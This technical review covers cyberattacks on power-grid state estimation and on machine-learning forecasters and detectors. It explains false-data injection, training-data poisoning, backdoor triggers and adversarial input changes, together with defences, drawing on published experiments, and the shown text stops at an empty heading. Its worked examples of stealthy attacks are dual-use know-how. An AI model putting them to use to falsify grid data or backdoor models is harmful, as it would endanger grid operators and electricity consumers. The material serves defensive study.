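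These experiments used the DC model and old test networks. The four smaller systems represent parts of the American Midwest's grid in the early 1960s. Real grids also have varying voltage magnitudes and reactive power, the part of the power that oscillates between equipment and the network, and the AC model that includes them is nonlinear. Zografopoulos and colleagues give the equivalent attack for that model. If *h* is the function that relates the state to the readings, the attacker adds

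*a* = *h*(*x̂* + *c*) − *h*(*x̂*)

The shifted state then fits the false readings exactly as well as the original state fitted the true ones. In the DC model the attacker can add the same *a* all day, but in the AC model *a* depends on the current state *x̂*, so the attacker must keep recalculating it as the grid changes. An attack designed with the DC equations leaves some residual in an AC estimator, and the residual grows with the size of the attack. Nonlinearity makes the attack harder, but the estimator can still miss it. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) proposes a way to attack an AC estimator without knowing the line parameters.

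Even a perfect attack on the estimate may achieve little because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people usually take part in the decisions that follow, and experienced operators may recognise an anomaly.

### Protecting meters and adding independent ones

One response is to secure some of the meters so that an attacker cannot alter them. An attack then has to leave every protected reading unchanged. If the protected readings alone determine all the angles, the only *c* that meets this condition is zero, and no exact attack exists. In the three-bus network, protecting lines 1–2 and 1–3 is enough, because those two readings fix both angles. Engineers use the same requirement to decide whether a network is observable, meaning that its readings determine its state. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) analyses the two problems together.

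Determining *n* unknown angles takes at least *n* readings, so fully protecting the 300-bus system would require securing at least 299 of its 1,122 meters, more than a quarter. Lakshminarayana and Yau consider such major overhauls expensive, and infeasible for many existing systems, whose equipment often stays in service for decades. Partial protection is still useful because it can secure the angles that matter most and force the attacker to control more of the remaining meters.

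The operator can also measure the angles directly. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) records the voltage's phase angle and uses satellite time to compare it with angles elsewhere. A PMU at bus 3 would report −0.20 radians, while the falsified estimate would put the angle at −0.26. To make an exact attack impossible, the operator must place PMUs where they verify a sufficient set of the unknown angles. PMUs are costly, and their readings depend on accurate clocks. On a 60-hertz grid, a clock error of about 160 microseconds shifts the measured angle by 0.06 radians, which is the size of the discrepancy at bus 3. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that researchers have corrupted phase-angle measurements in a laboratory by imitating satellite timing signals. An attacker would have to coordinate the false timing signals with the false meter readings, so PMUs make the attack harder, provided that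 their data do not travel through the same compromised server.

### Changing the network: moving-target defence

Moving-target defence makes the attacker's knowledge of *H* out of date. Grid companies install D-FACTS devices on some transmission lines, mainly to steer power flows. These devices can change a line's reactance on command, which changes *H*. A false vector that the attacker calculated from the old *H* may then no longer fit, which gives the residual test a chance of detecting it.

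The early proposals changed the reactance of randomly chosen lines by random amounts. Lakshminarayana and Yau show that this does not guarantee detection, and the three-bus network illustrates why. The attack in the table alters the readings on lines 1–3 and 2–3. If the operator changes only the reactance of line 1–2, the false amounts still satisfy the new equations however large the change, so the attack adds nothing to the residual. If the operator raises the reactance of line 1–3 by 20 per cent, the attack produces a residual with a norm of about 0.006, well below the alarm threshold of 0.026. The attack would have to be about four times as large to trigger an alarm.

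Lakshminarayana and colleagues distinguish a "complete" defence, which leaves no old attack perfectly hidden, from one that detects attacks with high probability despite meter noise. A complete defence does not ensure a high probability of detection. It is also impossible for many networks. In the DC model, it requires at least twice as many lines as unknown angles, and the 300-bus test system has 411 lines for 299 angles. Operators of such a network can still choose changes that expose most attacks.

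Larger changes expose more attacks but cost more. The operator has normally set generation and reactances to minimise the cost of supply, so changing them cannot lower that cost, as *Moving-Target Defense Against Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids via Game Theory* (2020) notes. The changes can also increase power losses and make voltages less stable. Lakshminarayana and Yau compare the expense to an insurance premium, which the operator pays whether or not an attack occurs. The operator can reduce the expense by changing reactances only when a learned detector finds something suspicious, but the defence then depends on that detector.

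The operator must also repeat the changes before the attacker can learn the new *H*, preferably without revealing them. An attacker who reads the measurements can run the residual test on them with the old *H*, and a sudden mismatch would show that the network had changed. The commands to the D-FACTS devices also need protection, because an attacker could read them to learn the new reactances or forge them to control part of the grid. Lakshminarayana and Yau think encryption is feasible, since the commands go to few devices and might be needed only about once an hour. The evidence for moving-target defence comes from theory and simulation, and Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe it as a candidate for future adoption.

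### What this means for AI

An AI model that takes the estimated state as its input inherits any error in it. Suppose line 1–3 in the example can safely carry 0.25. The falsified estimate puts its flow at 0.26, so a model that recommends corrective action would respond to an overload that does not exist. More dangerously, if the true flows on lines 1–3 and 2–3 were 0.26 and 0.16, subtracting 0.06 from each reading would hide a real overload. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe both effects in optimal power flow, where invented congestion raises costs and prices, and hidden congestion can lead the program to send even more power over an overloaded line. A surrogate model trained to imitate that program would make the same mistakes, and better training would make it reproduce them more closely.

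This kind of attack gives the model a false but physically possible grid state, and the model's response may be right for that state. The attack does not exploit a flaw in the model, so adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs, would help little. A model that ignored an apparent overload because it might be false would also ignore real ones.

AI can also help with detection. The residual test compares the readings at one moment with one another, whereas a learned detector can compare them with past days, the weather or the usual relationship between loads. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (2020) studies an attacker who falsifies load patterns, for example to hide excessive consumption, and adjusts the generation and flow readings to match. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct normal records,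 so a record it reconstructs badly is unlike those it was trained on. In the three-bus case, a load of 0.42 at an hour when bus 3 normally draws 0.30 might stand out in this way, even though its residual is zero.

A learned detector can still miss some false measurements. A false load of 0.32 could easily pass for ordinary variation, and a genuine but unusual load could cause a false alarm. The detector is also one more model that an attacker can try to fool.

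The residual test is still useful alongside the new detector because it limits how an attacker can deceive a model. When the altered readings also go through state estimation, the test misses an adversarial change only if the change is close to the form *Hc*. This restriction is severe in a well-metered grid. If all meters are equally accurate and the attacker alters the readings in a random direction, on average a share (*m* − *n*)/*m* of the change's squared size ends up in the residual. That share is one third in the three-bus network and about 73 per cent in the 300-bus system. An attacker who uses a method from image recognition and ignores the network's equations may therefore trigger the residual test before fooling the model.

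This protection covers only the readings that the estimator checks, so an attacker can alter the weather data or household meter records used to forecast demand without producing any residual.

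## Experiments with poisoned training data

Companies train forecasting models on unchecked weather data and meter records. A false value that does little harm on the day it arrives can affect every forecast from the next model trained on it. Researchers have studied this kind of poisoning less than attacks on running models. Agah and colleagues, who reviewed work on both, attribute this to an assumption that training is secure. They also found that fewer of the poisoning studies propose ways to make models more robust.

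### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who poisons a model cannot choose its errors directly. The attacker changes the data, the operator fits a model to them, and the attacker gains only from the errors that the fitted model then makes. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* writes this as one optimisation inside another:

max over *D*ₚ of *L*(*D*ₜ, *θ̂*), where *θ̂* minimises *h*(*θ*; *D*ₜᵣ ∪ *D*ₚ)

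Here *D*ₜᵣ is the clean training data, *D*ₚ is the poisoned records, and *h* is the error that the operator minimises to obtain the model's fitted parameters *θ̂*. The attacker wants the model to fail on the cases in *D*ₜ, and *L* measures its error on them. In practice there are also limits on *D*ₚ, such as how many records the attacker can reach and how far each can change without looking odd.

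A small archive shows how the two levels interact. Suppose it holds 1,000 hours, of which 100 are hot afternoons with a true load of 1,000 megawatts. An attacker lowers the records for 20 of those afternoons by 10 per cent, to 900 megawatts. A model that learns the average load for hot afternoons computes

(80 × 1,000 + 20 × 900) / 100 = 980 megawatts

The poisoned model will predict 20 megawatts too little on every hot afternoon. Its mean error over all 1,000 hours shifts by only 2 megawatts, because its predictions for the other 900 hours are correct.

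Since the operator's fit is a simple average, the attacker can calculate the effect in advance: each record lowered by 10 per cent moves the forecast by 1 megawatt. A shortfall of 50 megawatts would take 50 such records, or 20 records lowered by 25 per cent. The second option requires less access but is easier to spot. A neural network has no such formula, so in principle the attacker has to retrain a copy of the model to test each set of changes. Agah and colleagues note that the computation this requires has led some researchers to work purely on making poisoning faster.

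The attacker's aim determines which cases belong in *D*ₜ. For general degradation, *D*ₜ covers every case the model handles, so the damage shows up in its overall accuracy. For a targeted attack, *D*ₜ contains only a few cases, such as the hot afternoons. In a backdoor attack, *D*ₜ contains inputs that carry a trigger, such as a particular ripple in the previous day's readings, and the attacker also tries to keep the model accurate on all other inputs.

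### Where false records enter

An attacker can corrupt data when a sensor takes a reading, when someone labels it, or when a server stores it. Stored data is the most obvious target. *A Multi-module Robust Method for Transient Stability Assessment* (2024) considers an intruder who gains access to the servers holding data for models that predict whether a grid will remain stable after a disturbance. The intruder can falsify the grid's recorded response or change only its label from "unstable" to "stable".

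The attacker may be able to poison the training data without breaking into the archive. If the company retrains its models periodically, false readings sent over several months would enter the next training set, and the file permissions and access log would look normal.

Records of real instability are scarce, so engineers fill many training sets with simulations. A changed line limit in the simulator's input file would make many of the resulting examples wrong in a consistent way. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* that researchers who build surrogate models of optimal power flow usually generate examples in one software environment and transfer the files to another for training, and that someone could alter the files on the way.

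A grid company that buys a trained model has even less to inspect, because the vendor may not share the training data. The coordinator of federated learning has a similar problem, because the participants train a model jointly without pooling their raw data.

### Load forecasts: outlier removal and robust fitting

In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) corrupted load forecasts even though an outlier detector screened the training data. They attacked both multiple linear regression and neural networks, using public data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition. Agah and colleagues report that the attack succeeded by altering load records, temperature records or both.

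Screening can fail when there are enough false records to distort the statistics used to detect them, as the hot-afternoon archive shows. The 20 false records lower the mean to 980 megawatts and raise the standard deviation from zero to 40. A record of 900 is then only two standard deviations below the mean, so a rule that discards anything beyond three would keep all 20. If the attacker had falsified just one record, the rule would have removed it, because it would have been almost ten standard deviations below the mean.

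Jiao, Tang and colleagues, in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, also find that extreme outliers are easy to identify and carefully designed changes are much harder. They therefore propose a forecasting model designed to tolerate false data that goes undetected. The simplest example of robust fitting is to replace the mean with the median. In the hot-afternoon archive, the median stays at exactly 1,000 megawatts until the attacker has lowered half the records.

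That result depends on every true load being identical. If the true loads instead vary around 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of 50, and the attacker lowers 20 randomly chosen records by 100 megawatts, the mean is still about 980 but the median is about 985, so the robust fit removes only about a quarter of the error. Many of the false records look like records of ordinary mild afternoons, and the two can't be reliably distinguished using these loads alone. Robust fitting works best against a few large changes, which an outlier detector might also catch.

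Yue, Hong and Wang (2019), in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*, developed an anomaly detection method to clean contaminated load histories before forecasting. More information about each hour would help a detector. Given the temperature, it might flag 900 megawatts as too low for a particular afternoon, unless the attacker had also lowered the recorded temperature.

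### Federated forecasts: screening shared updates

Household load data reveal when people are at home, which makes federated learning attractive to electricity companies. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed parameters to a server. The server combines these updates into a new shared model and sends it back. Agah and colleagues point out that federated learning reduces any one participant's influence but gives attackers more places to enter.

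Qureshi and colleagues (2022) experimented with a federated load forecaster built from a neural network designed for sequences. They assumed that an attacker controlled some of the participants and sent poisoned parameters to the server. As a defence, they used spectral clustering, which groups updates by similarity so that the server can find a group that behaves differently from the rest.

Suppose ten participants propose a change to one parameter. Nine propose an increase of 1, and an attacker proposes a decrease of 20. The average is a decrease of 1.1, so a single participant has reversed the direction of the change. If the server took the median instead, the parameter would increase by 1. *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (2022) instead limits the attacker by having participants send only the sign of each proposed change. The attacker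 then has one vote against nine, regardless of the size of its proposed change.

These rules are effective against a few participants who send extreme updates. They are weaker when the attacker controls many participants, or when a compromised meter supplies moderately false readings to software that otherwise trains as intended. The resulting update may look no more unusual than one from a bakery or a house with electric heating. Screening too strictly would discard updates from such customers and make the forecast worse for them. The server cannot check the readings because the arrangement is designed to keep them private.

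### Detectors and classifiers

Poisoning a detector's training data can make it miss events that have little effect on its average accuracy. Agah and colleagues describe two early examples. Takiddin and colleagues (2021) showed that poisoned meter data could mislead detectors of electricity theft. A customer who under-reports consumption while the company is collecting training data may cause the detector to treat that pattern as normal. Kamal and colleagues (2021) attacked a classifier that identifies events on local networks from fast, time-synchronised sensors. If the classifier is wrong, operators may misunderstand what has just happened on a feeder.

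In the doctoral thesis *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado (2026) first attacked a neural network that sorts electrical signals, each made up of 640 values, into 17 classes, one for normal signals and 16 for disturbances. He decided where to add noise to the training data by using explanation methods, which rank input values by their influence on the model's output. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and wanted it to classify disturbances as normal.

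When trained on clean data, the network was 98.15 per cent accurate and mistook an average of 26 disturbances for normal signals. Adding noise to the 43 values that two explanation methods both ranked as important reduced accuracy to 97.05 per cent and raised the average number of these errors to 276, though the number varied widely between runs (standard deviation 372). Adding noise to only 15 values had a smaller but more consistent effect, raising the average to 96 (standard deviation 38) and reducing accuracy by less than half a percentage point. That fall is within the variation between runs on clean data, so an engineer who checked only overall accuracy would have no reason to investigate.

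Untargeted noise was far easier to notice. When Sánchez Collado added it to 160 randomly chosen values, average accuracy dropped to about 69 per cent. In one example, the network classified all 1,425 transient spikes in the test set as normal, although the noise was not aimed at that class. This was probably because a brief spike leaves most of the signal looking normal. An engineer would probably reject a model with such low accuracy before using it.

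The same approach gave mixed results against intrusion detectors in substations. For a detector that monitors streams of digital measurements, targeted poisoning increased the number of attacks classified as normal traffic from 81 to as many as 197, and overall accuracy fell from 99.53 to about 99 per cent. A second detector, which monitors a different communication protocol, classified no attacks as normal after any version of the poisoning. Both used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, so the difference presumably comes from the data. Normal and malicious traffic may be easier to tell apart in the second network.

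Two other experiments in the thesis did not require access to the stored data. One simulated false satellite time signals by shifting timestamps within limits that other researchers had achieved on a commercial time server. The shifts affected 68,303 of 84,000 records and reduced the first detector's accuracy from 99.52 per cent to between 93.30 and 97.78 per cent, depending on the type of signal. In the other, an attacker on the network replayed valid packets while an intrusion detector was collecting training data. The detector's accuracy fell from 98.86 to 68.44 per cent at the highest level of poisoning. Since about 62 per cent of the whole data set was attacks, always raising an alarm would have been nearly as accurate. Format checks would not have caught the replayed packets, because they were genuine.

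*A Multi-module Robust Method* defends against false labels with label correction, in which the training procedure revises labels that conflict with what the model has learned from the other examples. This suits cases where an attacker has flipped a modest number of labels at random. It is riskier when the attacker has flipped most labels for one rare kind of instability, because the few correct labels would then look like the mistakes.

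### Learned optimisers and pricing agents

Poisoning can make a model recommend generator settings that are physically impossible as well as expensive. Agah, Li and Mohammadi tested three surrogate models of optimal power flow on a 200-bus system, each trained on 200 examples. The attacker knew the data set and had a rough idea of the model's structure. The attacker changed each recorded demand by up to 75 per cent, in the direction that would most increase the model's error.

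One surrogate was trained with a penalty for breaking network limits. Another, called DC3, repaired its solution in several steps. The third, LOOP-LC, passed the neural network's output through a fixed calculation that converts it into settings within the limits. On average, the outputs missed the optimal value by the following percentages:

| Surrogate model | Clean training data | Poisoned training data | Settings within limits after poisoning? |
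|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for breaking limits | 11 per cent | 220 per cent | No |
| Repair in steps (DC3) | 2 per cent | 277 per cent | No |
| Fixed conversion (LOOP-LC) | 4 per cent | 11 per cent | Yes |

LOOP-LC resisted the poisoning best because its limits come from equations that engineers supply, not from the poisoned examples. An attacker would have to alter the equations or the limits to remove this protection. The attack still nearly tripled its error, so a company could lose money for a long time on settings that looked valid.

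The experiment provides less evidence about whether such an attack would go unnoticed. Agah, Li and Mohammadi considered a bound of 75 per cent hard to detect because most of the input values were small. On a real grid, a three-quarters drop in demand would stand out against the surrounding hours, as would generator settings that cost several times too much. The researchers also used a simplified attack that increases a given model's error without calculating how retraining would change that model. An attack based on a full solution of the two-level problem might do more harm with smaller changes.

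Agah and colleagues also describe an attack by Gunn and colleagues (2022) on a reinforcement-learning agent that sets electricity prices to maximise profit. The agent tries prices, observes the results and estimates which change in its behaviour would increase its reward. The attack altered the recorded experience so that this estimate pointed in the opposite direction. Depending on the case, the agent stopped improving, lost money or increased peak demand. The increase in peak demand matters most for the grid, since prices meant to spread consumption out could concentrate it in the busiest hours.

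Independent checks of such experiments are rare. Sánchez Collado tried to run the code behind the pricing attack but could not retrieve the data it needed. Of the 34 papers he surveyed on attacks against learned models in smart grids, only six provided source code, and only one of those programs ran without modification.

### Backdoors in fault detection and forecasting

Two 2026 preprints extend backdoor attacks to grid operation. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) trained a model to recognise abnormal voltages on a simulated 123-bus feeder. The model matches a graph of the network's state with a short written description, such as the location of a fault. The attacker wants the model to report "no fault" when a trigger is present.

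A second neural network planted the backdoor by adding small patterns to examples of normal operation during training. Those examples kept their correct "no fault" label, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. The model learned to associate the pattern with normal operation, and an attacker could later hide a real fault by adding the pattern to its readings. Jean and Kuniyilh varied the share of altered examples from 10 to 40 per cent. They report that the attack succeeded at 10 per cent and became more effective as the share grew.

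The backdoored model was 84 per cent accurate on clean data, compared with 87 per cent for a model without the backdoor. An operator would not have the second model for comparison and might accept 84 per cent as the best the method could do. But the attack assumes a strong attacker, who has compromised some of the devices that take part in training, can observe the model's errors while it learns, and can later alter live readings. This fits a malicious supplier better than an outsider who has changed a few files.

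Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, measured what happens when a backdoored forecast reaches the program that runs a local network. Their method, GridTroj, searches for the forecast errors that would disrupt operation most, then trains a forecaster to produce those errors whenever the preceding readings contain a trigger. The researchers tested it on four standard networks and three tasks: voltage control, lowest-cost scheduling, and a combined task that included electric-vehicle charging.

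In the scheduling task, the result was on average 1.3 per cent worse than the best possible when the forecaster was clean and 18.5 per cent worse when the backdoor was triggered. In voltage control, the share of voltages outside the permitted band rose more than sixfold, from 0.12 to 0.80 per cent, although more than 99 per cent of voltages stayed within the band.

In one case on a 33-bus network, the triggered model predicted too much solar power, so the battery did not charge enough in advance. The network then had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt vehicle charging in the evening. The settings for transformers and capacitors, which control voltage, did not change. When the network could reduce vehicle charging as needed, the attack mainly cost money. When Chen and colleagues removed that option, their program could not find a schedule within the limits. Shedding flexible load,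 a measure unrelated to AI, was therefore a defence against the attack.

Without the trigger, the forecaster behaved almost normally, with a mean squared error about 9 per cent higher than a clean model's on the 33-bus network. Chen and colleagues then tested whether two anomaly detectors trained on clean data could recognise the poisoned data. The chance that a detector would rate a random poisoned record as more suspicious than a random clean one was 0.504 for one detector and 0.505 for the other, where 0.5 is guessing. For an older backdoor method, the figures were 0.66 and 0.73, and that method sometimes produced obviously impossible data, such as solar power at night.

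Chen and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker cannot see the forecaster's structure or parameters. But the attacker still has considerable access, since it can see the inputs and outputs of both the forecaster and the scheduling program. GridTroj trains the forecaster and the trigger generator in turn, which suits an attacker who supplies the finished model. An attacker who can only add records to an archive would have to rely on a trigger developed on one forecaster also working on another.

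None of these experiments took place on a working grid, and their assumptions about the attacker differ as much as their targets:

| Experiment | What the attacker knew or controlled | What changed in training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal classifier, Sánchez Collado | Full knowledge of the model | 43 of the 640 values in a signal | Disturbances accepted as normal: 26 to 276, very variable |
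| Power-flow surrogates, Agah, Li and Mohammadi | The data set and roughly the model's structure | Demands, by up to 75 per cent each | Two of three models broke network limits |
| Fault detector, Jean and Kuniyilh | Part of the training process and live readings | 10 to 40 per cent of examples | Triggered faults reported as normal |
| Solar and demand forecasts, Chen and colleagues | Inputs and outputs of the forecaster and scheduler | Selected examples, with a trigger and false outcomes | Extra scheduling cost: 1.3 to 18.5 per cent |

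### Why ordinary testing can miss the damage

Engineers normally set aside part of an archive to test a model. If they reserve a random fifth of the hot-afternoon archive, about four of the 20 false records will fall into the test set, and its hot afternoons will also average about 980 megawatts. The model will appear unbiased because the false records skew the test set in the same way as the training data.

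Comparing forecasts with correct readings after deployment would eventually reveal the error, but perhaps not quickly. Suppose forecasts for hot afternoons normally miss by about 30 megawatts in either direction. After nine hot days with independent errors, the uncertainty in the average error is about 10 megawatts, and a persistent shortfall of 20 megawatts begins to stand out. A cool summer might not have nine hot days. If the company retrained its model in October, nobody would see the first effect until the following June, and by then staff might have overwritten the logs showing who changed the archive.

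A fall of 2 per cent on hot afternoons could also come from an innocent change in demand, caused by new rooftop panels or more efficient air conditioners. The pandemic, for example, altered demand in PJM's area.

Rare events are even harder to study. If an archive contains 10,000 ordinary records and 20 confirmed examples of one type of fault, changing five of the fault labels removes a quarter of the evidence about that fault but affects only 0.05 per cent of the archive. If half the confirmed examples go into the test set, each one accounts for 10 percentage points of the measured detection rate, so a poor result could easily be due to chance.

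### Provenance and trusted test data

Data provenance means keeping a record of where each value came from and who changed it. If the company had saved a protected copy of the hot-afternoon archive before the attack, comparing the two versions would reveal all 20 changes without any statistics. Digital signatures applied at the meter could show that someone had altered a reading in transit or in storage. These measures address attacks on stored data, which most of the experiments assume.

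Neither measure shows whether a reading was true when the meter signed it. A tampered meter, a false time signal or a dishonest customer would produce false data with a perfect history. The operator then needs a second source, such as a substation meter that measures the combined load of many households. A large difference between that reading and the sum of the household meters, after allowing for losses, would point to a problem among them.

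A trusted hold-out set lets the company avoid testing on corrupted data. The company collects a smaller set of readings through a separate route, verifies them and never uses them for training. In the hot-afternoon example, this set would reveal the 20-megawatt error as long as engineers reported the error for hot afternoons separately. An average over all hours would show only the 2-megawatt shift. For rare faults, the company might have to create trusted examples in a separate simulator, which would need the same protection as the data.

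Even a perfect hold-out set is a poor test for backdoors, because it is unlikely to contain the trigger. The models from Jean and Kuniyilh and from Chen and colleagues would have passed such a test with only slightly reduced accuracy. Buyers can ask for the training data and retrain the model themselves. This removes a backdoor that exists only in the vendor's parameters, but may recreate one that is in the data. Buyers can also run a second forecaster from a different supplier, trained on different data, and investigate when the two disagree. A trigger designed for one model might not affect the other, although both would still fail if they depended on the same false weather feed.

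## Experiments with small input changes to forecasters, detectors and network models

A false weather feed can mislead a forecasting model even if the model was trained on clean data. Researchers borrow most of their methods for finding such adversarial inputs from image recognition, and some work much worse on grid measurements.

### Searching for the worst small change

The attacker looks for the change *δ* to the input *x* that most increases the model's loss *L*, subject to an explicit limit:

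‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*

The norm ‖*δ*‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and *ε* is the largest size the attacker allows. With *p* = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any one input, which suits an attacker who must keep every reading within its normal error. With *p* = 0, it counts the altered inputs, which suits an attacker who controls only a few meters.

The fast gradient sign method finds an approximate answer in one step. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* lists how quickly the loss rises as each input increases. The attacker moves every input by the full *ε*, in whichever direction raises the loss:

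*δ* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

Engineers calculate a similar gradient when they train a neural network, except that they hold the inputs fixed and adjust the parameters.

Suppose a demand forecast on a hot day uses temperatures from ten weather stations, and each station adds 30 megawatts to the forecast for every degree Celsius. If an attacker lowers all ten temperatures by 0.5 degrees, the forecast falls by

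10 × 30 × 0.5 = 150 megawatts

Ordinary errors of the same size mostly cancel. If each station is independently 0.5 degrees too high or too low, with equal probability, the forecast error has a standard deviation of

30 × 0.5 × √10 ≈ 47 megawatts

Chance would produce the full 150-megawatt shortfall on only about one day in 1,024, when all ten stations happened to be too low.

Adding stations makes the forecast more resistant to random errors but not to the attack. With 100 stations each contributing 3 megawatts per degree, random station errors would cause a forecast error with a standard deviation of only 15 megawatts, while the attack would still lower the forecast by 150. A model with many inputs can therefore be very accurate in normal use and still respond strongly to a coordinated change in them.

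One step finds the worst change here because the forecast responds to temperature in a straight line. A neural network's response usually bends. Suppose demand is lowest at 18 degrees and rises by 30 megawatts for each degree above that, because of air conditioning, or below it, because of heating. The temperature is 18.2 degrees and the attacker wants the lowest possible forecast. A single step of 0.5 degrees overshoots to 17.7, and the temperature-related demand rises from 6 megawatts to 9. Two steps of 0.1 degrees reach 18 and reduce it to zero. The iterated method, often called projected gradient descent, recalculates the gradient after each small step:

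*x* ← Π[*x* + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*)]

Here *α* is the step size, and Π keeps each input within *ε* of its true value. To lower the forecast, an attacker replaces *L* with the negative of the forecast.

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient directly. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate it by raising and lowering each input slightly in turn and comparing the two outputs, which takes two queries per input for each step of the attack. Hourly temperatures from ten stations over one day make 240 inputs, so each step would need 480 queries.

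A transfer attack finds a change on a substitute model and applies it to the target without querying it. It can work because both models have learned the same real relationships. In the weather example, the attack would be the same whether the substitute's forecast changed by 20 or 40 megawatts per degree at each station, since the method uses only the sign of the gradient.

### Falsified temperatures in demand forecasts

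In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) attacked neural networks that predict demand from past demand, temperature and the calendar. They tried both querying the target model and using a substitute model. The attacker altered only the temperatures, because operators mostly get these from outside online services but keep the model well protected. Changes of a few degrees drastically altered the forecasts. In simulations based on real demand data, the false forecasts raised operating costs and could lead to load shedding or to generator schedules that were impossible to follow.

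In a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) simulated the effect of false load forecasts on two test networks. The simulated operator used the false forecast to decide which generators to start the next day, then had to meet true demand with them. An attacker who knew the network's layout chose a limited number of local forecasts to falsify. On a 14-bus network the attack caused load shedding with high probability, and on a 118-bus network local attacks had system-wide effects. But the simulation shed load as soon as the scheduled generators could not meet demand. A real operator would often have other options first, such as starting a fast gas turbine or buying power from a neighbouring grid, so shedding would probably be rarer.

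Both studies call their attacks black-box, although the attacker knows which type of model the operator uses. Chen, Tan and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to query the model when a company sells forecasts as a service. When an operator runs its own model, a transfer attack might still work if the attacker could obtain similar demand and weather data.

Part of the damage in such an attack comes from the false input rather than a flaw in the model. If demand really rises by 300 megawatts when the whole region warms by one degree, the forecaster in the weather example responds correctly to false weather, and a simple regression would make the same mistake. The model is flawed only to the extent that its forecast moves further than real demand would. Testing a simple regression on the same false temperatures would help to separate the two effects.

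*HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which adversarial changes also degraded renewable-energy forecasts and state estimation.

### Surrogates that fail on true inputs

A surrogate model can give a badly wrong answer even when every input is correct. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) tested a surrogate that predicts voltages and power flows on a 14-bus network. The surrogate is a graph neural network, which passes information between buses along the lines connecting them. It has about 7.5 million parameters and was trained on 48,600 solved cases.

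Parker first searched for inputs on which the model's output differed most from the solution of the AC power-flow equations. He kept the loads fixed, so the search could change only the power and voltage settings at generator buses, within their permitted ranges. The largest voltage error was 0.08 per unit, or 8 per cent of the nominal value. The largest reactive power error was 3.7 per unit, or 370 megavars on a base of 100 megavolt-amperes. Across the 87 adversarial inputs from all his searches, the mean squared error was 0.7, compared with 0.0003 on the training data.

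He then started from training cases and looked for the smallest change that would make the model predict an acceptable voltage (at least 0.94 per unit) when the true voltage was 0.90 or lower. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing no more than two inputs. In one case, changing the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 per unit was enough.

An operator who relied on this surrogate to check a plan could approve one that breaks the voltage limit. The attacker would only need to get those settings into the plan, without falsifying a measurement. An optimiser that used the surrogate could also find them without any attacker, because it searches for settings that pass the surrogate's check.

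The 26 failed attempts do not prove those cases are safe, because the search method can miss solutions. Parker also expects that varying the loads would produce worse errors. Many of the harmful inputs had generator voltages near their lower limits, and he suggests adding training examples in that range.

Small input changes can also leave an ordinary optimisation without a solution. In *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, Chevalier and Wheeler (2025) calculated the smallest change in loads that would do this to optimal power flow, even if the running generators could readjust freely within their limits. They used the DC model and no learned component. They measured each attack by the sum of the squared load changes, which was 0.178 on a 14-bus network and 0.0547 on a 57-bus network. The corresponding norms are about 0.42 and 0.23 per unit.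 On the 57-bus network, the attack slightly raises or lowers many loads, which makes it hard to notice.

Chevalier and Wheeler established these minimums by calculating an upper and a lower limit for each. The upper limit is the size of the smallest load change they found that defeats every possible schedule. The lower limit is the size up to which their best rule for adjusting the generators can handle every load change. If the two limits are equal, no smaller attack exists. They agreed to within 1 per cent on six of seven networks. On the seventh, which had 118 buses, the upper limit was 0.580 and the lower limit was 0.409.

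The two kinds of failure differ in whether they produce a warning. In Chevalier and Wheeler's case, the new loads exceed what the network can serve within its limits, and a conventional solver reports that it has found no solution. Parker's surrogate returned plausible voltages that did not satisfy the equations, with no sign of trouble. Solving the equations once for the final plan would expose the error, although it would reduce the time the surrogate saves.

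### Why image-style attacks often fail on false-data detectors

An attacker who wants to hide false data from a learned detector must also pass the residual test and preserve the data's intended effect. Zografopoulos and colleagues compared how the fast gradient sign method performs on images and on a false-data detector. On images, the success rate rose quickly with larger changes, while the pictures still looked much the same. The success rate against the detector stayed low as the residual kept growing, so the residual test caught the readings before the attack became effective, as the theory would suggest.

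More successful attacks start with false data that already pass the residual test and adjust them so they still pass. Researchers have built such attacks by modifying the Carlini-Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change to an input that causes a wrong classification.

Adjusting false readings to evade a detector can undo the attack, even if the readings stay consistent with each other. In the three-bus network, adding 0.06 to two readings made line 1–3 appear overloaded, at 0.26 against a limit of 0.25, and raised the apparent load at bus 3 from 0.30 to 0.42. If a learned detector rejects any load above 0.36 at that hour, the attacker can halve both changes, which keeps the readings consistent and lowers the apparent load to 0.36. But line 1–3 then appears to carry only 0.23, so it no longer looks overloaded.

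Published experiments show the same trade-off. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that attacks that fool the detector more often generally preserve less of the original false data. The trade-off is probably milder on a large network than on a three-bus one, because the attacker has many more consistent combinations to try.

### Can an attacker with little information succeed?

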